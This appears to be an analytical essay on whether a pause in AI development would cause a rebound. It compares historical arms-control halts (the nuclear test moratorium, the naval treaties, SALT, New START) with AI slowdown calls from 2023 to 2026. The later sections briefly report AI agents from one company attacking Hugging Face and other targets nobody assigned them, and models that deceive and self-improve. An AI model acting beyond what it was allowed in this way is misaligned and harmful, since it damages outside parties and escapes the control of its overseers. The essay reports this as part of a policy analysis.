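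Permanent stagnation leads to eventual catastrophe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because even a small yearly risk adds up over unlimited time, but a temporary pause adds only the risk of the years it lasts. In one of their simulations, a sudden ten-year leap in technology, made when the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to just under 66%. If the present risk is anything like that, a year's delay would reduce the chance of survival very little.

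They also consider changes that speed up or slow down all technology equally. But an AI pause would not restrict vaccines, disease monitoring or most of the economy. They accept that slowing particular dangerous technologies while supporting protective ones may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all technology.

### Have other technologies rebounded?

AI Impacts searched graphs of other technologies' progress for past cases of overhang, in which progress stopped while an essential input kept improving, as chips might during an AI pause, and then jumped when work resumed. It found no clear example.

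The closest case to an overhang was the land speed record. According to AI Impacts, nobody broke it for 24 years from 1939, while engines kept improving. When drivers began setting records again in 1963, speeds rose quickly, but they did not catch up with the old trend, and the rapid growth did not last. The record also stood still for 12 years from 1909 and for 27 years from 1970, but AI Impacts does not count either of those halts as an example of overhang.

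This is mild evidence against a dramatic rebound. It suggests that a better input does not automatically lead to a leap in progress, perhaps because people also need time to learn how to use it. It also fits Gan's model in one respect, because development in that model speeds up after a pause but does not fully catch up.

However, few of the graphs can test the idea. An overhang requires people to stop using an input while it keeps improving and then start again, and most technologies never went through that sequence. The human altitude record, for instance, has not changed since 1970, so there has been no restart to observe. Land speed records also interested only a few enthusiasts, whereas several of the world's richest companies would be ready to resume AI development as soon as a pause ended. Gan assumes that computing power grows fourfold each year, and no engine improved that fast.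 The naval treaties between the world wars are a closer match for a deliberate halt, but another war was approaching, so it is hard to tell how much of the later shipbuilding was a rebound.

### Is overhang just a sign of bad design?

Supporters of pausing can reply that only a badly designed pause lets chips pile up. A treaty could stop production of training chips, as the hardwired pause would, or control the restart. Gan describes a restart in which a lab that had paused for a year would use an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half. It would then develop AI at its old pace and could use the rest of its computing power for safety research or serving customers.

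The two designs differ in how well they would hold up if a pause ended early. Restart rules are part of the treaty, so they would probably disappear when it collapsed. Nobody could count on a company to keep most of its chips out of capability research while a rival used all of its own. Limits on production would keep slowing development for a while after a collapse, because factories would need time to make the missing chips. If the treaty had also retired existing training chips, developers would have to replace them before they could even return to their old speed.

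Limits on chips can also increase risk. In Gan's model, if nobody learns anything and *ζ* is 1, they remove the one benefit of the pause, so the risk after a year is 76% instead of 70%. If *ζ* is 2, they cut the risk from 78% to 76% after one year and from 95% to 77% after three. The limits therefore add some risk if a fast rebound is harmless, but can prevent much more if it is dangerous.

Limiting chip production is more valuable as insurance against a rebound the longer the pause could last. A treaty that limits only training would place less of a burden on chipmakers and would probably be easier to agree on, but it would leave the largest overhang if it collapsed after several years.

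## What happened when earlier arms agreements failed?

No AI treaty has ever collapsed, so nobody can check Gan's predictions about breakouts and rebounds against a real case. But governments have rejected, evaded and withdrawn from limits on other weapons for a century, and records show how fast they armed before, during and after each attempt. It is harder to say whether they would have armed more slowly without the attempt, so each case also needs a rough estimate of how fast they would have armed without it.

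### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to put nuclear technology under international control. Its delegate to a new United Nations commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an agency that would control the raw materials for bombs and run all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and in December it declined to endorse the plan.

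Neither country slowed its bomb program during the talks. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, and its stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to 50 in 1948 and 299 in 1950. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

The arms race sped up after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the United States and the Soviet Union conducted seven tests between 1945 and 1950, then 18 in 1951 alone. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes an American debate in late 1949 over whether to respond to the loss of the nuclear monopoly with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Even without Baruch's proposal, Stalin would still have wanted a bomb and the United States would still have reacted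 to it, so the early arms race would probably have looked much the same.

Scholars disagree about why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One attributes the failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and warns that an AI agreement that froze one country's lead would look just as unfair to its rival. The second explanation fits the Soviet demand that America disarm first. But a fairer offer might have failed too, since Stalin's nuclear weapons program was already running.

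The failure did not rule out later agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, by which time the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

A second rejected proposal also seems to have done little damage by itself. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and the Soviet Union refused within two weeks (McDonnell, 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). A year later, American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union without permission. The United States had started developing the plane before it made the offer, so the flights would probably have gone ahead anyway.

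### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States and the Soviet Union were already moving in opposite directions on germ weapons before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. President Nixon had renounced the weapons in 1969, and the United States finished destroying its stocks in 1973. The Soviet Union, which had worked on them since the 1920s, expanded its program. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organization that hid military work behind civilian research on drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it grew to about 30,000 people.

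In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the biological weapons program in 1992.

Without the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States would likely still have had no germ weapons program and the Soviet Union a large one. Critics of arms control see the convention as the clearest case of a treaty that disarmed only the honest side. The Soviet Union did cheat on a huge scale for more than 15 years before anyone exposed it. But the United States had given up germ weapons three years before the treaty existed, because it thought them of little military use and relied on nuclear weapons to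 deter an attack.

The treaty might even have encouraged the Soviet program, if leaders in Moscow saw more value in a weapon that their rival had promised not to build. Alibek recalled a different motive. He and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspections could have corrected. The convention also lacked both deterrents from Gan's game, since it provided no way to detect a breach and the United States had no wish to restart its own program.

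Supporters of the convention point out that more than 180 countries have since joined and that almost none admit to wanting germ weapons. It is hard to know how many would have built them without it.

### Three years without nuclear tests

The best-documented failure is the pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. Radioactive fallout from American, Soviet and British tests had spread around the world and frightened the public. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the negotiations through declassified American documents. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. That August, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the three countries agreed that talks on a permanent ban would start on October 31. All three hurried to finish tests in the weeks before that date.

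The table gives the number of tests in each year, from the Arms Control Association's tally.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
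| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

The moratorium stopped tests but not warhead production. The American stockpile tripled, from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,200 in 1961. Wellerstein writes that the lack of testing held back new warhead designs while both arsenals grew. In Gan's model, chips likewise pile up during the AI pause.

The moratorium on nuclear testing was informal. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union declared that it was abandoning the moratorium, and it resumed testing two days later.

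### How long had the Soviet Union been preparing?

President Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for months while its diplomats negotiated. American intelligence supported him in an estimate written a week after the first test. It judged that workers had been preparing the test sites for many months in case the Soviet Union decided to resume testing, and that the decision itself came in late July (State Department, Office of the Historian, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, 1961).

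The decision to resume testing probably came earlier. According to Wellerstein, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called his nuclear scientists to the Kremlin on July 10 and told them that testing would resume that fall. The physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only one who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He thought the tests would have little technical value and would damage international security.

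Outside estimates of the preparation time ran longer. Time's *The Atom* reported in November 1961 that most experts thought the Soviet Union must have prepared for at least a year, and that some suspected secret underground explosions throughout. The Arms Control Association's tally, however, lists no Soviet tests in 1959 or 1960. Officials in Washington thought in November 1961 that practical preparations had probably begun that spring and design work in 1958, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. They worried that even a signed treaty would not stop such preparations.

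Soviet scientists designed and built a 50-megaton bomb, the largest anyone has ever exploded, in about four months. They reused a casing from a project the government had dropped years earlier and a design principle they had first tested in February 1958. American laboratories also had unused ideas, and Time magazine estimated that they had developed about 30 weapons without testing them.

The United States took much longer to respond in full. It resumed underground testing in mid-September, but larger explosions had to take place in the atmosphere, and it was not ready for those until late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. Kennedy gave his reasons for the delay in an address to the nation, The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said that top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen, and that his government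 had studied keeping them on standby and found it impossible.

During the delay, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in tests of large weapons. Before the moratorium, the United States had held 20 tests of weapons of one megaton or more, and the Soviet Union had held 16. By the end of 1961, the Soviet total had reached 30. Kennedy told Americans that the new tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union superiority. He was more worried about what another series might achieve if the United States did not test as well.

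### Did the moratorium lead to more tests?

The United States and the Soviet Union held 355 nuclear tests between 1958 and 1962, an average of 71 a year, even though they held none for almost three years in the middle of that period. That may be more than they would have held without a moratorium, depending on the testing rate used as the baseline.

| If there had been no moratorium | Tests from 1958 to 1962 | Effect of the moratorium |
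|---|---|---|
| Testing continues at the 1957 rate of 48 a year | 240 | 115 more tests |
| Testing keeps growing by 12 a year, as it did on average from 1955 to 1957 | 420 | 65 fewer tests |

Neither projection is reliable, because three years of data are weak evidence of a trend. But testing was growing fast before the pause, so the second projection is probably closer. If so, the rush of tests before the pause and the surge after it offset most, but not all, of the tests the pause prevented.

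Not all of the surge was a rebound, either. In the summer of 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union were confronting each other over Berlin, and according to the intelligence estimate, Khrushchev resumed testing partly to look strong. He would have had the same reason to hold frightening tests even without a moratorium. The estimate also lists technical motives that had grown stronger over time, especially the wish to develop missile defenses. These motives are closer to what critics of an AI pause mean by overhang.

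Britain hardly took part in the surge. It held no tests in 1961 and two in 1962, compared with five in 1958. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* found that the government was very reluctant to resume and that neither its military nor its scientists lobbied hard for tests. By contrast, the Pentagon and the US weapons laboratories pressed for tests throughout the moratorium, and Khrushchev claimed to have faced similar pressure. How much a country increases testing after a moratorium seems to depend partly on whether groups within it have been pushing to resume.

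### A trap, or a step toward a treaty?

In 1962, Kennedy said the United States now knew enough about secret preparations "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He believed the Soviet Union had used talks to keep the West from testing while it prepared its own tests, and that it would do so again if it could. People who regard an AI pause as a trap can cite the same record.

The other interpretation begins with the summer of 1958, when scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests of one kiloton or more and 90% of underground tests of five kilotons or more. That finding persuaded Eisenhower to stop testing. Diplomats then spent three years learning what each side would accept, and by the spring of 1960 they had agreed on the outline of a ban that would exempt small underground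 tests.

A data error and the downing of an American U-2 spy plane helped wreck the negotiations for a nuclear test ban. In January 1959 the United States announced new data suggesting that many more small earthquakes looked like nuclear tests than the Geneva scientists had thought. It therefore asked for more inspections, and the Soviet Union used the request as an excuse to stall. The data were wrong, but the work was so secret that the mistake took years to discover. Then, in May 1960, Soviet forces shot down the U-2 two weeks before a summit at which the leaders might have settled the remaining differences.

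Inspections remained the main obstacle. American negotiators had originally asked for about 20 visits a year, and by early 1963 Kennedy would consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of fear makes arms control rare.

Negotiators resolved the impasse by banning only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, so it needed no inspectors. American negotiators had first proposed a version of this ban in 1959, during the moratorium. The failed talks therefore contributed to the treaty by supplying a fallback and showing why the broader ban was out of reach.

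The test ban treaty owed more to events after the moratorium ended than to the moratorium itself. Burr and Montford credit the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, secret messages between the leaders, a conciliatory speech by Kennedy, and a shared wish to restrain China's nuclear program. An essay in The New York Review of Books puts more weight on the Soviet economy, which could not pay for weapons, a space program, foreign aid and consumer goods at the same time. Fear of fallout would have kept growing if testing had never stopped, so some treaty might have followed without the moratorium, perhaps a year or two earlier or later.

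Kennedy did not apply his own lesson strictly. In January 1963 he postponed tests while new talks went on, but said that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy, 1963). This time he kept the laboratories ready. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that a ban with few inspections carried some risk, but argued that having no treaty would be riskier for the United States. McNamara was comparing an imperfect agreement with the no-attempt baseline, while his military critics compared it with one that nobody could evade.

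### A treaty that two nuclear powers refused to join

More than 100 countries signed the 1963 test ban treaty, but France and China did not. France held 50 more atmospheric tests, and China held 23, including its first in 1964. Neither came close to overtaking the treaty's members, which were far ahead and could keep testing underground.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. From 1964 to 1970 they together held about 61 tests a year, almost twice the average for 1955 to 1957. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made the arms race easier in one respect, because it turned underground testing into a routine. It largely failed to slow the development of weapons.

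The 1963 test ban did more to protect health than to slow the arms race. Fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, according to a study that Burr and Montford cite. After 1963 the two superpowers stopped adding to this fallout, except when some underground tests leaked gas and particles, which occasionally crossed borders (National Security Archive, 2013). An AI limit that companies could meet by moving their work elsewhere might likewise remove one danger without slowing progress.

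### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed to scrap dozens of ships, stop most battleship construction for ten years, and keep their fleets in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. France and Italy accepted smaller shares. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the halt through 1936.

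The halt held for the ships it covered, and from the signing in February 1922 to the end of 1936 the three largest navies began only two battleships, both British and both allowed under the treaty. But the Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could build, so the navies competed in cruisers of exactly the permitted size until the 1930 treaty capped those too. Japan then designed the *Mogami* class as light cruisers, with 15 small guns each, and later replaced these with the larger guns that the treaty had restricted.

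Navies also put effort into aircraft. The United States and Japan turned the hulls of unfinished battleships and battle cruisers into aircraft carriers, as the Washington treaty allowed. Japan's navy developed long-range land-based bombers, partly to make up for the ships it could not build.

Japan gave two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and walked out of the talks on a new treaty in January 1936. It was already designing the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was almost twice the treaty limit. British shipyards began two battleships on January 1, 1937, the day after the treaties lapsed, and three more later that year. The United States began ten between October 1937 and January 1941.

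Without the treaties, the naval building race of 1921 might have continued for years. It might also have slowed by itself, since Japan's navy was taking almost a third of the national budget and Congress was reluctant to pay for more ships. The treaties probably saved money in the 1920s, and did not cause the war that followed. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Germany was rearming, so the navies would have expanded in the late 1930s anyway.

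American budgets seem to have held the navy back more than the treaties did, which counts against some critics' claim that the treaties left the democracies weak while Japan prepared to fight. The American fleet was below the treaty limits until Congress voted in 1934 to build up to them. In December 1941, Japanese land-based bombers sank the *Prince of Wales*, one of the two British battleships begun on New Year's Day 1937.

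### SALT and the use of bargaining chips

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972. One restricted missile defenses. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

Before the freeze, the Soviet Union had increased its land-based long-range missiles from fewer than 300 in 1965 to about 1,500, while the United States had stopped at 1,054. The freeze ended that growth, but the number of warheads kept rising. Between 1972 and 1980, the American total for missiles and bombers grew from roughly 5,700 to more than 9,000, and the Soviet total from roughly 2,500 to about 6,000.

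The agreements did not cause most of this increase. The United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, and the Soviet Union was bound to follow. Without SALT there would probably have been as many warheads and more missiles to carry them. Defenders therefore see the freeze as a modest success that prepared the way for deeper cuts later. Critics argue that it limited missiles, which both sides had finished building, and left them free to compete by adding warheads to each one.

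The talks encouraged some weapons that might not otherwise have existed. A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government develops partly to trade away. This worked once, when the Nixon administration persuaded Congress to fund a missile defense system and then traded most of it away in 1972. A year later Henry Kissinger, who led American policy on the talks, supported a long-range cruise missile for the same purpose, but the armed forces came to value it and the United States kept it. Defense officials also made their support for the 1972 agreements conditional on funding for a new submarine and bomber.

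AI negotiations could produce the same incentive. A government that expected a treaty to set limits in proportion to existing computing power would have a reason to build data centers first.

### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It took effect in 2011, and in 2021 the two governments extended it to February 5, 2026.

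New START had been failing for years before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The limits still roughly held. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

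In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea but did not formally respond before the deadline. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

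No rapid buildup immediately followed the end of New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on February 11 that Russia would keep its forces steady if the United States did, and an American official indicated that the United States would expand its forces only if the president ordered it. Neither side could use inspections to check that the other was keeping its word.

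Progress on a replacement has been slow. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On November 19, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing risks, but Hilotin found no deadline, format or commitment to a new treaty (*'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026).

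Both countries could expand their deployed arsenals without building new missiles, because they had stayed within the limits by leaving many missiles partly empty and keeping spare warheads in storage. American Trident II missiles, for example, can carry up to 14 warheads, depending on the warhead type, but often carry fewer, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Analysts quoted in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* thought each side could load hundreds more within a few years. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could do it faster. This spare capacity is the closest existing parallel to an AI overhang.

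The American government argues that the treaty had outlived its purpose. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called a treaty with only one nuclear rival "inappropriate in 2026" because China is also expanding its arsenal, according to RFE/RL. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it says they must make large cuts before it accepts limits, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The Soviet Union took a similar position in 1946.

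Nuclear arsenals would have shrunk considerably even without treaties, because the Cold War had ended. In 1991, Washington and Moscow also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Supporters of New START, including Liang and Kimball (2026) in *New START on the Brink*, credit it and earlier treaties with most of the reduction in stockpiles since the Cold War, but its clearer contribution was that each government knew what the other had deployed. If the two now arm faster than they would have without any treaty, the most likely reason is that they can no longer check each other's deployments.

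### How much of this applies to AI?

Two or three governments decided the outcome in almost every earlier case. Similarly, two governments could stop most frontier AI development.

Chips can also be counted, like battleships and missile launchers, and the limits in these cases held best where each side could count what the other had. Hatz describes a study arguing that if inspectors concentrate on chips, verifying AI could be no harder than verification they have managed before. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. Research on better algorithms is hard to inspect, like the work of a germ laboratory. If a treaty limited only chips, companies would probably put more effort into algorithms, as navies turned to cruisers and aircraft when a treaty limited battleships.

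The involvement of private companies is a larger difference between an AI pause and the nuclear test moratorium. Governments owned the warheads and could order a stop to testing. Laboratories and generals lobbied against the moratorium, but they had no shareholders and lost no customers during it. An AI pause would leave several rich companies pressing for an early restart, and the British example suggests that this kind of pressure affects how strongly a country rebounds.

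AI also changes much faster than ships or missiles. The first of the British battleships begun in January 1937 took almost four years to enter service, so a rival had time to notice and build its own. An AI company with idle chips could resume training within weeks. But its researchers would have spent the pause running existing models and working on safety, so a government could keep them ready to resume more easily than Kennedy thought he could keep his weapons designers ready.

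McDonnell concludes from the Cold War that rivals cooperate on nuclear risks more readily when neither expects to gain on the other, when leaders think in decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. None of these conditions describes AI in 2026 very well. Leaders in both countries talk about relative advantage, developers think in months, and most of the tools for catching violators don't exist yet.

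A rebound as large as the one in nuclear testing would also be far more dangerous after an AI pause if, as Gan assumes, building a more capable AI system carries its own risk of catastrophe. The 244 tests that the two superpowers held in 1961 and 1962 spread fallout and improved their weapons, but no test could destroy the world by itself.

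## What have the attempts to slow AI since 2023 done to the race?

Researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies have publicly asked developers to slow down several times since 2023, and the developers' responses are the closest thing to direct evidence of how such calls affect the AI race. Developers mostly carried on as before, and there is little sign that the calls made them go faster. A Chinese company's plan to build superintelligence, which critics cite as one example of a backlash, came before the call that supposedly provoked it.

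### The calls of 2023 and 2025

The open letter calling for a six-month pause came out on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, including Elon Musk, wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading company stopped. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about what to pause, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5.

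About a year then passed before any company released a model clearly better than GPT-4. OpenAI's rivals spent that year trying to catch up, so the gap between releases doesn't show that the letter worked.

Amodei has since argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He wrote that studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Belrose made a similar objection at the time. Amodei thinks this objection no longer applies, since current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

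At a government summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration about the dangers of frontier AI. At another in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. Each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had met them.

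The Statement on Superintelligence followed on October 22, 2025. It called for a prohibition with no end date, much more than a six-month pause, and no leading developer agreed to it.

### Anthropic asks its rivals to slow down

In 2026 a company in the race also called for a pause. Anthropic proposed a coordinated one on June 4 in *When AI Builds Itself*, co-written by its co-founder Jack Clark. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wanted several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The company admitted that this would be difficult, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the arrangement would need both the United States and China.

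Anthropic risked little by making the offer under those conditions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* described it in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept", since some rival would always refuse. Five days after making the proposal, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

Some of Anthropic's own researchers wanted more done about safety. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, describes two who left around the start of September. Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton left the safety team to work on evaluations from outside, and said AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

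Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, a few days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

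Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets outsiders check what the company does but doesn't slow it down. The second step would need an antitrust waiver. The third might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the SALT agreements and considered barely possible.

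Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the essay the same day. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also let evaluators in. In an interview released that day, he said he would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If he is right, people would see fewer new models while companies kept racing in private.

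Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated that he agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. None of the executives who agreed with Amodei announced a slower training schedule that week.

### What governments answered

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He called the warnings a hoax during a live phone call with Huang and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His adviser David Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks also suspected that they wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals and that they were worried about lawsuits over cyberattacks.

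The companies wanted to coordinate because one company stopping alone mostly changes who leads, and Sacks's answer leaves that out. But he was right that they could do some things without help. For example, Anthropic later delayed a training run on its own.

Chinese state media were just as hostile. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes a China Daily editorial that compared the American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list". The Global Times saw a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei had asked in the same essay for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train on American models' answers.

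Yet on September 14, the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework that warned of a tendency toward recursive self-improvement. The framework said the possibility of AI outrunning human control "demands attention and vigilance". The standards body could hardly have drafted it in the two days since Amodei's essay, so the concern was probably its own. China Daily also called for the two countries to cooperate on dangers neither could manage alone.

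Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed on the incident channel and further talks, but their agreement included no limits on AI and nothing to verify. Amodei deserves little credit for this, because officials had already planned AI talks for mid-September. On September 26 Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also opposed working with China on AI, arguing that a country in the lead should not open up to its rival (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Trump and Xi set no limits on AI at their November meeting in Shenzhen either.

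Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It is the closest the American government has come to an answer. Each company promised internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the one-page text has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

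None of the four promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord did gain deadlines. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form their teams and hire their auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for the controls were due by January 31, 2027.

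### Did the calls provoke a backlash?

None of these attempts ended in a signed treaty, so no country could cheat on one or fall behind by obeying it. Their record can show whether a rejected call or a vague, voluntary promise makes competitors speed up, but not what would happen if a real pause collapsed.

A call can provoke only what comes after it. The table lists events that might look like a backlash.

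| Event | When | Call that might have provoked it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk registers his own AI company, xAI | March 9, 2023 | Open letter | March 22, 2023 |
| OpenAI keeps GPT-4's size and training methods secret | March 14, 2023 | Open letter | March 22, 2023 |
| Alibaba presents its plan for superintelligence | September 24, 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | October 22, 2025 |
| Anthropic's models begin to improve about twice as fast | Around October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | October 22, 2025 |
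| Microsoft announces a superintelligence team | November 6, 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | October 22, 2025 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | Amodei's essay | September 12, 2026 |
| Google releases four Gemini 4 models | Mid-October to November 18, 2026 | Amodei's essay | September 12, 2026 |

The first three can't be reactions. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, presented its plan at a company conference four weeks before the 2025 statement came out, though critics cite the plan as a response to it. Musk had registered a competitor to OpenAI before he called for a pause, which is evidence about his sincerity but not about the letter's effect on the race.

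Microsoft's announcement came about two weeks after the statement, but a more obvious cause was its new agreement with OpenAI on October 28, which had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself.

A chart of Anthropic's acceleration would be the most misleading, because the acceleration is measured from October 2025, the month of the statement. METR studied the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and nobody has suggested that the campaigners' call for a ban led Anthropic's engineers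 to use AI more. The 80% figure is very uncertain, and the index used to measure the improvement may exaggerate it, because it covers well-defined tasks that are easy to check.

### Releases, money and secrecy after September

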